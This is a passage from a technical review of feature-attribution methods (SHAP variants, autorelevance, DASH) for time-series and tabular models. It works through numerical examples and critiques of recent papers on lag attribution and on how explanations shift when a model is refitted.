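Applied papers differ in how much they conclude from such charts. *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* (2026) computes SHAP for each weather variable at each of 30 past positions, and warns against reading the values as biological causes or as evidence that a group of inputs has predictive value of its own. *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (Pratap, Pawar and Sengupta, 2025) draws stronger conclusions. It fits a random forest to quarterly data from 2000 to 2023 and uses Shapley values and PDPs to identify the primary drivers of Indian inflation, including expected and past inflation. It also reports that the influence of past inflation increases sharply once that inflation passes 5% to 6%.

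If people base their expectations partly on past inflation, some of its effect runs through expectations, and how much is attributed to each input depends on the method and the model. Pratap and colleagues found that the forest gave more weight to expected inflation, while a linear regression gave more weight to past inflation. The forest's forecasts were more accurate, which is a reason to prefer them but doesn't show which of the two related inputs moves prices. The 5% to 6% threshold describes where the forest's predictions change, and a central bank would need other evidence before treating it as a property of the economy.

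To find when a cause acted in an autocorrelated system, an analyst needs a model of how the system evolves. In *Causal explanations of outliers in systems with lagged time-dependencies*, Schwarz, Oberpriller and Klaassen (2026) attribute an abnormal value to the shocks that hit each variable at each past moment instead of to the lagged values. They start from a known causal graph, estimate how each variable depends on its causes, and compute each shock as the part of the variable's value that those causes don't explain. Then they randomly redraw some of the shocks, measure how likely the anomaly still is, and use Shapley's formula to average over the combinations of redrawn shocks. This kind of analysis would distinguish the history 0, 0, 1, 1 from 1, 1, 1, 1 in the series with coefficients 1.6 and −0.7.

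They tested it on a simulated factory with two groups of machines, a battery, and a cooling system with a five-minute delay, and introduced faults into it at known times. Given enough lags, the method located both the faulty component and the time of the fault. Some faults need a long window. For example, a sudden loss of battery charge can cause peaks in power consumption much later, and the method can't attribute those peaks to the loss if the window doesn't reach back that far.

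## Do the SHAP variants made for time series solve the problem?

The time-series variants solve parts of the problem. Researchers have adapted SHAP to time series by changing the unit that receives credit, the rule for filling in missing lags, or the way the model is trained. Some of these changes remove the off-support inputs that marginal SHAP creates. But when lags are strongly correlated, the lags a model uses often differ from those that carry information, and no variant shows both in one set of attributions.

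### Giving credit to groups of lags

The simplest change is to treat several lags as one player in Shapley's game. In the earlier forecast, 1.6·lag 1 − 0.7·lag 2 with both lags at 1, grouping the two lags leaves only one player. The forecast is 0 when the group is missing and 0.9 when it is known, so the group receives 0.9. Marginal, conditional and time-ordered SHAP all give this number, because no coalition contains one lag without the other. The total also stays the same if a refit moves weight from one lag to the other without changing the forecast. However, the analyst can no longer tell which lag the 0.9 came from.

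The shapr package groups all lags of a variable by default when it explains forecasts. Jullum and colleagues show both settings on daily temperatures. With separate lags, a two-lag model forecasts a temperature 10.7 degrees below the average of 15.3, and shapr attributes −5.98 to lag 1 and −4.67 to lag 2. In a second model, which also uses wind speed, they group the lags. For the forecast one day ahead, shapr attributes −8.90 to past temperatures and −1.05 to wind speed. For two days ahead, it attributes −8.59 and −2.11. Grouping makes it easier to see how much the wind matters and avoids a doubtful split between neighbouring days.

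With more than one group, the filling-in rule matters again. WindowSHAP, which Nayebi and colleagues introduced in 2023, cuts the history into windows of adjacent time steps and gives each window one attribution. Suppose the two-lag model also receives lags 3 and 4 but ignores them, and all four lags equal 1:

| Method | Window with lags 1 and 2 | Window with lags 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.9 | 0 |
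| Conditional SHAP | 0.62 | 0.28 |

If only the older window is known, the expected forecast is 0.55, because high values in this series tend to persist. Conditional SHAP therefore attributes part of the forecast to the older window, although the model does not use it.

Marginal SHAP still produces unrealistic histories at the border between windows. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) built a grouped marginal SHAP explainer for hourly electricity demand. It replaces a missing day with 24 consecutive hours from the training data. Those hours form a realistic curve, but it may not fit the days on either side. The main gain is speed, as one explanation takes 26,000 model calls instead of 4.4 million.

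TimeSHAP, by Bento and colleagues (2021), can give credit to whole variables, whole time steps or single cells (one variable at one time step). According to Hertel and colleagues, TimeSHAP replaces missing data points with the mean. In a linear model this is the same as marginal SHAP, so with time steps as units the two lags again get 1.6 and −0.7. Mean replacement also makes no sense for some inputs. For example, there is no average weekday, and a week of seven Mondays is not a realistic substitute.

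### Filling in a missing lag with a prediction

An early attempt to build autocorrelation into SHAP did not change the rule for filling in missing values. In *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022) introduced VARSHAP, which replaces the linear regression inside KernelSHAP with a vector autoregression, a linear model that predicts several series from their past values. VARSHAP converges to the same SHAP values as KernelSHAP because least squares estimates both regressions in the same way. In their experiments they filled in missing values with zeros, and they acknowledge that the method still assumes independent inputs.

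For an autoregressive model, they derive the usual attribution for a linear model, except that they measure the lag's distance from the filled-in value instead of the mean. The choice of filled-in value can largely determine the result. If both lags are 15 degrees and the series averages 14, filling in the mean gives attributions of 1.6 and −0.7, while filling in zeros gives 24 and −10.5. Their formulas for models with moving-average terms, which use past shocks as inputs, are less well supported. The proof replaces each shock with the difference between two successive values, which is correct for a random walk but not in general.

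The autorelevance functions of July 2026 do change the filling-in rule. To calculate the autorelevance of one lag, the analyst

1. predicts that lag from all the other lags with a linear regression,
2. puts the predicted value in place of the real one and runs the forecasting model again, and
3. averages the squared change in the forecast, or the rise in its squared error, over a test period.

For a linear forecast, the squared change comes to

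autorelevance of a lag = coefficient² × the part of the lag's variance that the other lags can't predict

In the two-lag series, that unpredictable part is 0.114, so lag 1 gets 0.29 and lag 2 gets 0.056. A lag the model doesn't use gets zero, and the replacement value is one the series could plausibly have taken. This measure would also be correct for all three models in the July 2026 failure study.

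Its weakness is that it leaves out information that several lags share. The two values add up to 0.35, although the forecast explains 0.94 of the variance. If two lags were nearly identical, both would score close to zero, even if the forecast depended heavily on them together.

A second measure, the partial autorelevance function, applies Shapley's formula to deal with shared information. It measures how much each lag reduces the squared error, averages this over all coalitions and rescales the results to add up to 1. It fills in missing lags using either a linear regression or the forecasting model's own one-step forecasts.

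#### The test with coefficients 0.4, 0 and −0.5

*Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* tests both measures on 1,000 simulated values of a series with coefficients of 0.4, 0 and −0.5 at lags 1, 2 and 3. A good measure should give lag 2 little or no relevance. For a fitted linear model, the autorelevance of lag 2 was close to zero. The partial version gave small values to some other lags and much larger ones to lags 1 and 3. For an LSTM (a type of recurrent neural network) given nine lags, lags 1 and 3 again scored much higher than the rest. The paper presents these results only as charts.

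This is an easy test, because the coefficients imply an autocorrelation of only 0.42 at lag 1. The next table compares this series with a harder one that also has a zero coefficient at lag 2. The values assume that the model's coefficients equal the true ones and that a linear regression fills in the missing lags. Autorelevance is in units of the series' variance.

| Coefficients | Autocorrelation at lag 1 | Measure | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 |
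|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0, −0.5 | 0.42 | Autorelevance | 0.12 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.4, 0, −0.5 | 0.42 | Partial autorelevance | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| 1.2, 0, −0.25 | 0.97 | Autorelevance | 0.077 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 1.2, 0, −0.25 | 0.97 | Partial autorelevance | 41% | 32% | 26% |

In the harder series, the partial version assigns the unused lag 2 more credit than lag 3, which the model does use. The simple version still assigns lag 2 exactly zero, but its value for lag 3 is now so small that estimation error in a neural network could easily hide it.

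The paper's other tests don't fill this gap. In a nonlinear simulation, both measures correctly picked out lags 1, 12 and 13 for a neural network, but this is little evidence that they can tell a lag from its neighbours in a smooth series. In the test on monthly airline passenger numbers, the models used the series after differencing, a standard step that replaces values with changes and removes much of the autocorrelation.

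#### Filling in forwards only

*DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) adapts SHAP to models that use a patient's past visits to predict the time until an event such as death or a diagnosis. Its temporal version predicts each missing value from the previous time step with a linear model and adds random noise. The paper describes this as conditional sampling, but known later values have no influence on how earlier missing values are filled in.

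In the two-lag forecast, this method attributes 0.85 to lag 1 and 0.05 to lag 2, compared with 0.52 and 0.38 for conditional SHAP. If only lag 2 is known, the forecast averages 0.81, as in conditional SHAP. If only lag 1 is known, the method draws lag 2 from the whole dataset, and the forecast averages 1.6, as in marginal SHAP. The resulting attributions are the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues if lag 2 causes lag 1 and nothing else links them. This is a defensible choice for data ordered in time, but the method still produces the implausible jumps of marginal SHAP when only lag 1 is known.

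Anokhina and colleagues compared their estimates with known attributions on simulated patients, whose data included four variables with strong dependence over time. The root mean squared errors for two survival models were:

| Method | DySurv | Dynamic-DeepHit |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal DynSHAP | 0.0032 | 0.0273 |
| Marginal version (KernelSHAP) | 0.0064 | 0.0135 |
| Random noise | 0.0077 | 0.0265 |

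The temporal version halved the error for DySurv and doubled it for Dynamic-DeepHit, where it did no better than random noise on this measure. Anokhina and colleagues suggest that Dynamic-DeepHit may not have learned the linear correlations in the data, but they didn't test this. An analyst with a new model would not know in advance whether the temporal version would reduce the error or increase it.

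FIT and WinIT replace the linear prediction with a generator, a neural network trained to produce plausible values for missing observations. They score an observation by how much the model's output changes, without using Shapley's formula. The generator can capture nonlinear dependence, but realistic replacements don't guarantee that the score will detect an effect. Neither method detected the direct effect of lag 2 in the July 2026 failure study.

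### Training the model to accept missing inputs

All the methods so far have to substitute a value for a missing lag. SHAPformer, a forecasting model that Hertel and colleagues published in December 2025, avoids this. It is a Transformer, a neural network that combines its inputs using attention weights. During training, it hides each past day and each other input group, such as temperature or the hour of day, with a probability of 50%. Hidden inputs get an attention weight of zero, so the model learns to forecast from the remaining inputs.

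To explain a forecast, SHAPformer runs once for every combination of visible groups. The real dataset has 13 groups (seven past days and six other inputs), so there are 8,192 combinations. The method first divides the credit between the past load as a whole and the other inputs, then splits the load's share among the seven days.

On electricity demand data from the German grid operator TransnetBW, SHAPformer's typical error was 266 megawatts, versus 263 for an ordinary Transformer. Producing an explanation took 0.6 seconds with SHAPformer and about eight minutes with a standard SHAP explainer on the ordinary model. SHAPformer took considerably longer to train.

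Like the regression approach to conditional SHAP, this training minimises squared error, so SHAPformer estimates a conditional value function. If it were trained perfectly on the two-lag series, with each lag as its own group, it would give 0.52 and 0.38. SHAPformer therefore avoids off-support inputs, but it still credits lags that the full forecast doesn't need.

Hertel and colleagues argue that their explanations are true to both the model and the data. They are right in the sense that the model produces every forecast used in the explanations. But the explanations don't show how one faulty reading would change the complete forecast. The method also can't explain a model already trained in the usual way. The analyst has to train a new one, which may use its inputs differently.

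#### Comparison with known attributions

Hertel and colleagues tested SHAPformer on simulated electricity demand with daily, weekly and yearly patterns. To obtain known attributions, they applied SHAP to the simulation itself. They redrew the missing inputs 1,000 times and took care not to create impossible combinations, such as a weekday that changes partway through a day.

SHAPformer's estimates were close to the known importance of most inputs, and it assigned almost no importance to two columns of pure noise. But it clearly underestimated the importance of the month. Hertel and colleagues suggest that the month's effect was too small compared with the noise in the data.

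The masked training may have contributed. In the simulation, the month only shifts the general level of demand, and any visible day from the past week also reveals that level. The month is therefore useful mainly when all seven days are hidden. If SHAPformer hides each day independently, all seven are hidden in only one in 128 training examples.

Standard explainers applied to an ordinary Transformer were further from the known attributions. That comparison favours SHAPformer, because the known attributions account for the dependence between inputs and the standard explainers mostly do not. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that other attributions could be valid under other assumptions. More importantly for lagged inputs, the known attributions treat the past week's demand as a single total, so the test does not show how well SHAPformer divides credit between days, let alone neighbouring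 hours.

### Planted lags and deletion tests

*TempShap* (October 2026) gives every cell its own attribution instead of grouping them. It measures how much each cell reduces the forecast's squared error, so it can explain a forecast only after the outcome is known. It fills in missing cells with their mean.

The earlier planted-lag results showed that it can locate an influential stretch of the input window. A second experiment compares it with other methods. One variable mattered only around position 9 of a 24-step window, counted from the oldest value, and another only around position 17. The average positions of the attributions were:

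| Method | Unit that gets credit | First variable (true: 9) | Second variable (true: 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempShap | Cell | 9.4 | 16.4 |
| PAX-TS | Cell | 9.4 | 15.2 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | Variables grouped over a time segment | 13.0 | 11.5 |

PAX-TS changes one cell at a time and doesn't use Shapley values. GroupSegment-SHAP's 11.5 is the middle of the window, the same value a flat profile would give. WindowSHAP produced no separate timing for the two variables. So coarse groups lose the timing in practice, as they did in the two-lag example.

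However, the simulation drew the inputs independently at each time step, so no variable was correlated with its own past, although variables were correlated with one another at the same moment. According to the appendix, this design ensures that the information exists only at the planted positions. The design also removes the autocorrelation that makes lag attributions unreliable. With autocorrelated inputs, the network could have learned to use neighbouring positions instead, and no result in the paper shows what attributions TempShap would then produce.

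The real datasets contain hourly weather, hourly oil temperatures from an electrical transformer and daily exchange rates. Their true attributions are unknown, so the paper uses a deletion test, which removes cells in order of estimated importance and scores a method higher if the forecast deteriorates sooner. TempShap's ranking beat that of PAX-TS in 24 of 27 runs when the test replaced deleted cells with their means, but in only 3 of 27 when it replaced them with values predicted from the remaining cells.

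The paper doesn't explain this reversal, but the two-lag forecast suggests a reason. TempShap's rule gives lag 1 an average value of 1.51 over the series and lag 2 an average of −0.56. A negative value is supposed to mean that the input makes the forecast worse. Yet when lag 1 is known, adding lag 2 reduces the mean squared error from 0.55 to 0.06. Lag 2 makes the forecast worse only when lag 1 is set to its mean, because the term −0.7·lag 2 then pushes the forecast in the wrong direction.

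A deletion test that replaces removed inputs with their means recreates this artificial situation. TempShap's ranking removes lag 1 first, and the error jumps to 2.62, although a forecast made without any inputs would have an error of only 1. If the test instead fills in lag 1 with a prediction from lag 2, the error is 0.35. The ranking also removes lag 2 last, after any inputs that the model ignores, so the test can keep predicting lag 1 from it. Deletion tests therefore tend to favour explanations that fill in missing values the same way the test does. Anokhina and colleagues point out the same bias in their own deletion test.

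### Which variants are reliable, and in what sense?

TimeSHAP and VARSHAP are as faithful to the fitted model as marginal SHAP, and they depend just as much on off-support inputs. TempShap is faithful in the same way, but to the model's errors rather than its forecasts. The simple autorelevance function describes how the model uses a lag for inputs close to real data, but it ignores shared information. SHAPformer and partial autorelevance describe which lags are informative, so a high value for a lag doesn't prove that the full forecast uses it.

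Being correct about the data-generating process is harder, and only tests with known answers can provide evidence for it. Few of those tests used inputs that resemble a real series:

| Test | Dependence between successive inputs | Did it check separate time steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Autorelevance, three-lag series | Autocorrelation of 0.42 | Yes |
| TempShap, planted positions | None | Yes |
| SHAPformer, simulated demand | Strong daily cycle | No, only the past week as a whole |
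| DynSHAP, simulated patients | Strong | Yes |

Only the DynSHAP test used data with strong dependence over time and also checked individual time steps. In that test, the variant designed for such data improved the attributions for one model and worsened them for the other. A more convincing test would add a known effect at a single lag of a series with an autocorrelation above 0.9 and report the attribution of every lag, not just an average position.

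There is even less evidence on whether the attributions stay stable when the model is refitted. Grouping lags should help when a refit only shifts weight among lags in the same group. Experiments on the other variants rarely test this. TempShap's real-data experiments used three training runs per model, and Hertel and colleagues trained each network five times on the real demand data. The two studies report the spread of deletion scores and forecast errors across these runs, but not the spread of the attributions.

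## How much do explanations change when the model is refitted?

Refitting a model can reverse its explanation while hardly changing its predictions. Consider the family of models

f = w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2

where both inputs have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The model with w = 1 uses only x1, and the model with w = 0 uses only x2. Their predictions differ by x1 − x2, which has a variance of 2·(1 − 0.99) = 0.02, while the predictions themselves have a variance of 1. At the point (1, 1), marginal SHAP gives attributions of (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second.

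### The Rashomon set

Suppose the target is 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 plus noise with variance 0.2. The best model has w = 0.5 and a mean squared error of 0.2. Any other w adds 0.02·(w − 0.5)² to the error, so w = 1 and w = 0 both have an error of 0.205. An analyst would need about 650 test cases before this gap of 0.005 reached two standard errors. No number of test cases would separate w = 1 from w = 0, because their expected errors are equal.

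The Rashomon set contains all models of a given class whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote about the Rashomon effect in 2001, naming it after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici formalised the set in 2019. If the margin is 0.005 in squared error, the set contains these values of w:

| True weights of x1, x2 | Correlation 0.99 | Correlation 0.5 |
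|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.63 to 0.77 |

A model ranks x1 first when w is above 0.5. With true weights of 0.7 and 0.3, models in the set can rank either input first at a correlation of 0.99, but they all rank x1 first at a correlation of 0.5. With equal true weights, the ranking can change even at a correlation of 0.5, although the attributions barely change in that case.

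Conditional SHAP makes the attributions more stable, but their ranking can still change. At (1, 1) with a correlation of 0.99, x1's attribution rises from 0.495 to 0.505 as w goes from 0 to 1, and x1 ranks first only when w is above 0.5.

The flip rate is the share of refits that rank two features in the less common order. If 12 of 20 refits rank x1 first and 8 rank x2 first, the flip rate is 8/20, or 40%. Some studies instead report the share of pairs of refits that disagree, about 2·0.4·0.6 = 48% here. Both measures have a maximum of about one half.

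### First-mover bias in gradient boosting

Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time. Each new tree fits the residuals, the part of the target that earlier trees have not explained, and the model adds only a fraction of that tree's prediction, set by the learning rate. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that this sequential fitting makes attributions unstable. If the first tree splits on x1 rather than on a nearly identical x2, it removes part of the signal that the two inputs share. Both inputs become less useful, but according to the paper x1 still fits the residuals slightly better, so later trees choose it again and importance builds up on whichever input was used first.

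The paper's simplest derivation doesn't show that a first step on x1 increases x1's advantage over x2. It replaces trees with straight-line fits and assumes that the target is x1 plus noise. At a correlation of 0.9, x1 offers 1/0.9² = 1.23 times as much improvement as x2 both before and after that step, because x1 is the true cause.

When the target is the average of the two inputs, straight-line boosting alternates between them, which is the opposite of what the argument requires. With a learning rate of 0.1, a first step on x1 lowers x1's covariance with the residuals from 0.95 to 0.855, but lowers x2's only to 0.8645, so the next step uses x2. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this alternation but suggest that real trees break it because they split at thresholds, combine several inputs and often see only a random subset of the columns.

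The evidence for first-mover bias is experimental. Caraker and colleagues simulated a group of five equally important inputs with a correlation of 0.9 and measured how much of the group's importance went to the leading input. That share rose steadily as they added trees to a single model, but stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the attributions.

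### Why did one larger model do worse?

In their main experiment, Caraker and colleagues simulated 5,000 rows with 50 inputs in ten groups of five. Inputs were correlated only within their group, and the target was a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise. At each level of correlation, they generated new data and retrained the models 50 times. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between the importance rankings, where 1 means the same order every time.

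| Method | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.927 |
| Average over 30 reseeded models | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 |

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which trains about 15,000 trees in total but divides them among 200 separate models. They therefore attribute the large model's low stability to sequential training. A long sequence of trees gives an early choice more opportunity to reinforce itself.

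Correlation can't fully explain why the large model was less stable than the best tuned model. The gap was 0.017 when the inputs were uncorrelated and only slightly wider, at 0.025, when the correlation was 0.95. The large model also predicted less accurately at every level of correlation. Tuning it raised its stability at a correlation of 0.9 from 0.938 to 0.948, so poor settings account for some of the difference.

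### Averaging over refits with DASH

DASH stands for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. It has five steps:

1. Train 200 models with XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program, choosing their settings at random. Each tree sees only 10% to 50% of the columns, which forces different models to rely on different members of a correlated group.
2. Keep the models whose validation scores are close to the best.
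3. From these, select up to 30 models that differ as much as possible in which inputs they use.
4. Compute marginal SHAP for each selected model and average the attributions for each case and input.
5. Divide the spread of each input's attributions across models by its average importance. A high value is a warning that the input's attribution depends on the model.

In the simulation at a correlation of 0.9, DASH's third step selected about 12 models on average. Reseeding, which trains 30 models with the same settings but different random seeds, was just as stable as DASH. Caraker and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from averaging over independently trained models rather than from how DASH selects them. In a nonlinear simulation with the same correlation, DASH was more stable, at 0.887 compared with 0.857 for reseeding and 0.811 for the best tuned model.

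They also retrained models 50 times on three real datasets, keeping the data split fixed:

| Dataset | Best of 30 tuned models | Average over reseeded models | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer (30 inputs) | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductor (81 inputs) | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California Housing (8 inputs) | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

The largest gain was on the Breast Cancer data, where 21 pairs of inputs have correlations above 0.9 because radius, perimeter and area all describe the size of the same cell nuclei. On that data, choosing the best of 200 models instead of the best of 30 lowered stability to 0.339. On the Superconductor data, averaging the models with the best validation scores gave a stability of 0.976, so selecting for diversity did not help.

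Averaging over refits reduces the variation due to the model seed much more than the variation due to the data sample. Caraker and colleagues combined seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds and measured how much of the variation in importance came from each source. Compared with the best tuned model, DASH reduced the variation due to the model seed by 86%, but the variation due to the data by only 31%. A ranking that stays the same across model seeds may therefore still change with a new data sample.

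A more stable explanation can be further from the true mechanism. In a simulation with two inputs correlated at 0.9, only one of which affected the target, DASH gave the other input 8.9% of the credit, while the best tuned model gave it 6.8%. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH gave it 17.3%.

### The impossibility argument

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no better method could remove this instability from single-model rankings. They consider three properties that a ranking of inputs might have:

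- It is faithful if it matches the order of the attributions in the model it explains.
- It is stable if it is the same for every refit.
- It is complete if it puts one input ahead of the other in every pair.

No ranking can be faithful, complete and stable if one refit attributes more to x1 and another attributes more to x2. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say x1. If the ranking is also stable, it puts x1 first for both refits, which makes it unfaithful to the second.

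This argument is valid and applies to any attribution method, but the conflict arises only when one ranking must hold for every refit. A refused loan applicant needs an explanation of only one model, so that explanation can be faithful and complete without being stable. A biologist who wants a conclusion that doesn't depend on the random seed may have to accept a tie between two genes.

The argument also assumes that some refits rank the two inputs in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues justify this by symmetry. If swapping x1 and x2 leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, every model has a counterpart with the two inputs swapped and the same expected error. A training procedure that doesn't favor either input is equally likely to produce either model, so the flip rate is one half. This result requires the two inputs to be equally important as well as correlated.

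The researchers used Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, to check 305 theorems and lemmas derived from 16 assumptions. The check confirms that they follow from the assumptions, but it cannot show that real training satisfies the assumptions.

#### The ratio 1/(1 − ρ²)

According to one of the theorems, if two inputs have correlation ρ, gradient boosting gives the input it chooses first (x1) 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much importance as the other (x2). The term 1 − ρ² is the variance of the part of x2 that x1 can't predict. The theorem assumes that later trees choose between x1 at full strength and x2 at this reduced strength, and that importance is proportional to the number of splits. It ignores the signal in x1 that earlier trees have already used.

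At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a ratio of 5.26, but in simulations by Caraker and colleagues, the first input had only 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits, depending on tree depth. They used a learning rate of 1 there, although their derivation assumes a small one. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction and add a correction factor that improves its fit for trees with a single split.

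#### How similar must the importances be?

Caraker and colleagues varied the true coefficients of two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 and recorded how often refits changed their order. They did this twice, with very different results:

| Difference between coefficients | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, first test | 50% | 50% | 48% | 40% | 40% | 19% | 0% |
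| Flip rate, second test | 51% | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In both tests, a large enough difference in importance stopped the flips. But a difference of 0.2 gave a flip rate of 48% in one test and 0% in the other, and the paper doesn't explain why, so it remains unclear how large the difference must be at this correlation.

Real data also show that correlation alone does not make the order of importance unstable. In 32,581 loans from the lending platform Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Neither this pair nor the other two correlated pairs had a flip rate above 10%, the threshold above which Caraker and colleagues call a pair unstable. Age was about three times as important as credit history, so small changes in the model could not reverse their order. In the Breast Cancer data, the largest perimeter and largest area measurements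 had a correlation of 0.98, similar importance and a flip rate of 48%.

#### What a significance test can miss

To check a pair, Caraker and colleagues recommend refitting the model several times and dividing the average gap in importance by its standard error. They treat the order as stable if the result is at least 1.96. This tests whether the average gap differs from zero, which is not the same as whether a single refit gives a reliable order. Their own formula for the flip rate makes the difference clear:

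flip rate ≈ Φ(−Δ/σ)

Δ is the average gap, σ is the standard deviation of the gap across refits, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With 5 refits, a pair that only just passes the test has a flip rate of about 19%. With 25 refits, a smaller gap can pass the test, so a pair that only just passes has a flip rate of about 35%.

Reliably ranking two features with similar importance requires averaging many models. To keep the chance of the wrong order at 5%, the number of models needed is about 2.7·σ²/Δ², where Δ is the mean gap in importance and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across refitted models. For the largest perimeter and area measurements in the Breast Cancer data, that is about 120 models. In a test with 50 trained models, the flip rate was 45% for single models and 30% for averages of 25. It was zero for averages of 50, but only one such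 average can be formed from 50 models, so this result doesn't show whether a new set of 50 would give the same order.

### The survey of 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. In 71 datasets, at least two inputs had a correlation above 0.5. At least one such pair was unstable in 52 datasets, or 68% of all 77. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% among those with 20 or more.

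The 68% includes every dataset in which at least one correlated pair of inputs changed order often enough, even if both ranked near the bottom. The paper's introduction incorrectly describes it as the share of cases where the most important input changes.

Caraker and colleagues also call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 refits can miss unstable pairs. They give the survey's statistical power, the chance of detecting such a pair, as 32% in one place and about 60% in another. The survey section doesn't explain the difference, but the two figures match different true flip rates. A pair crosses the 10% threshold when at least 3 of the 20 refits give the less common order, and the chance of this is 32% if the true flip rate is 10% and 60% if it is 15%.

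Stable pairs can cross the threshold by chance, so the total isn't a lower bound, even though power is low for a single pair. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing. If a dataset had 50 such pairs, all independent, the chance that at least one would cross is 98%. Overlapping pairs are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a dataset with many inputs is still much more likely to be counted as unstable by chance than one with few.

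The way attributions are computed may also cause flips. The paper's sample code gives TreeSHAP no background data, so it runs in path-dependent mode, where attributions can change with the order of the splits even if the predictions don't. If the survey used the same code, some of its flips may come from the order of the splits rather than from differences between the fitted functions.

In several of the paper's other experiments, each seed also changed the split between training and test data. When Caraker and colleagues kept the split fixed on the Breast Cancer data, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435, so reseeding alone still made 23% of the pairs unstable. Without row or column sampling, XGBoost produced the same model for every seed, so a test that only changes the seed can miss instability that new data would reveal.

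### Lags, rolling means and monthly bills

Refitting doesn't always change which of two neighbouring lags ranks as more important, even when they are strongly correlated. In the earlier forecast, 1.6·lag 1 − 0.7·lag 2, the lags have a correlation of 0.94, but their order is stable. Moving 0.16 from lag 1's coefficient to lag 2's gives 1.44 and −0.54 and raises the mean squared error by about 5%. Making the lags equally important would require moving 1.15, which would more than triple the error.

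Rolling means are more troublesome. Forecasters often add the average of recent values to the lags themselves. In this series, the correlation between the latest value and the average of the last three is 0.95. If the model receives all three lags and their mean m, the inputs are exactly redundant because 3·m − lag 1 − lag 2 − lag 3 is always zero. Adding this expression to the forecast changes the formula but not a single prediction:

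f = 1.6·lag 1 − 0.7·lag 2

g = 0.6·lag 1 − 1.7·lag 2 − lag 3 + 3·m

When all inputs equal 1, both models predict 0.9. Marginal SHAP gives lag 1 the largest attribution for f (1.6) and the rolling mean the largest for g (3). A penalty on large weights would favour some versions over others, but that preference would come from the training method, not the series.

Caraker and colleagues predicted default among credit-card clients in Taiwan, using 10,000 of the 30,000 records. The inputs include each client's bills for six successive months, which are lagged values of one series and have correlations of up to 0.95. With 25 models, they report an average flip rate of 4% across the correlated pairs and 16% for the bills in months 5 and 6. They present these as the rates that remain after averaging, but 16% is exactly 4 out of 25, so the figure may instead describe the individual refits. Either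 way, the rates are far below the 50% expected if the order of the bills were random.

### Refitting or sampling noise?

Most of these results concern global rankings, which average over many cases. The explanation for one person can change even when the global ranking doesn't. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues, five income inputs, such as salary and bonus, had a correlation of 0.7 with one another. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants refused a loan, the main reason given for the refusal differed among 25 refits of the model.

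Explanations of single cases can also change without any refit, because many SHAP programs estimate attributions from a random sample of background rows. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates this sampling noise from the effect of refitting by using two random seeds, one for training the model and one for choosing the background rows that fill in missing inputs. Changing one seed while holding the other fixed measures each effect separately.

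One study compared the disagreement caused by refitting the model with that caused by resampling the background data. It used four datasets of 392 to 45,960 rows, with five seeds for each source of disagreement and 100 background rows per explanation. Refitting generally caused more disagreement between explanations on the smaller datasets, and background sampling caused more on the larger ones, although the pattern varied with the type of model. A plausible reason is that refitted models become more alike as the training data grow, while 100 background rows remain a small sample.

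Sampling noise can be large enough to change all of the top inputs in an explanation. In one credit example, Hwang and colleagues explained the same refusal by the same model twice, and the two lists of the three most important inputs shared no inputs. Such changes can occur even when the two sets of attributions are numerically close, because small shifts in size can reorder inputs of similar importance.

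The separation isn't complete, because KernelSHAP also samples coalitions when there are too many to evaluate, and the second seed did not control that step. Hwang and colleagues therefore don't attribute all of the remaining variation to the background rows. To measure only the effect of refitting, an analyst should use the same background rows for every refit and, where possible, an exact method such as TreeSHAP.

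The two papers by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads are preprints, and they don't corroborate each other independently because the same researchers wrote both. Hwang and colleagues, a separate team, provide support for the general finding that refits can change SHAP rankings. They did not test first-mover bias, the gains from DASH or the 68% figure.

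## If several fitted models agree, is the explanation more trustworthy?

Analysts often fit several models to the same data and put more trust in an explanation that holds for all of them. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026), for example, computes partial dependence plots (PDPs) for every model in a Rashomon set. It describes consistent plots as "strong evidence" that the effect reflects the phenomenon and not one model's architecture. The strength of that evidence depends on how the models differ and what they have in common.

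### Three kinds of agreement

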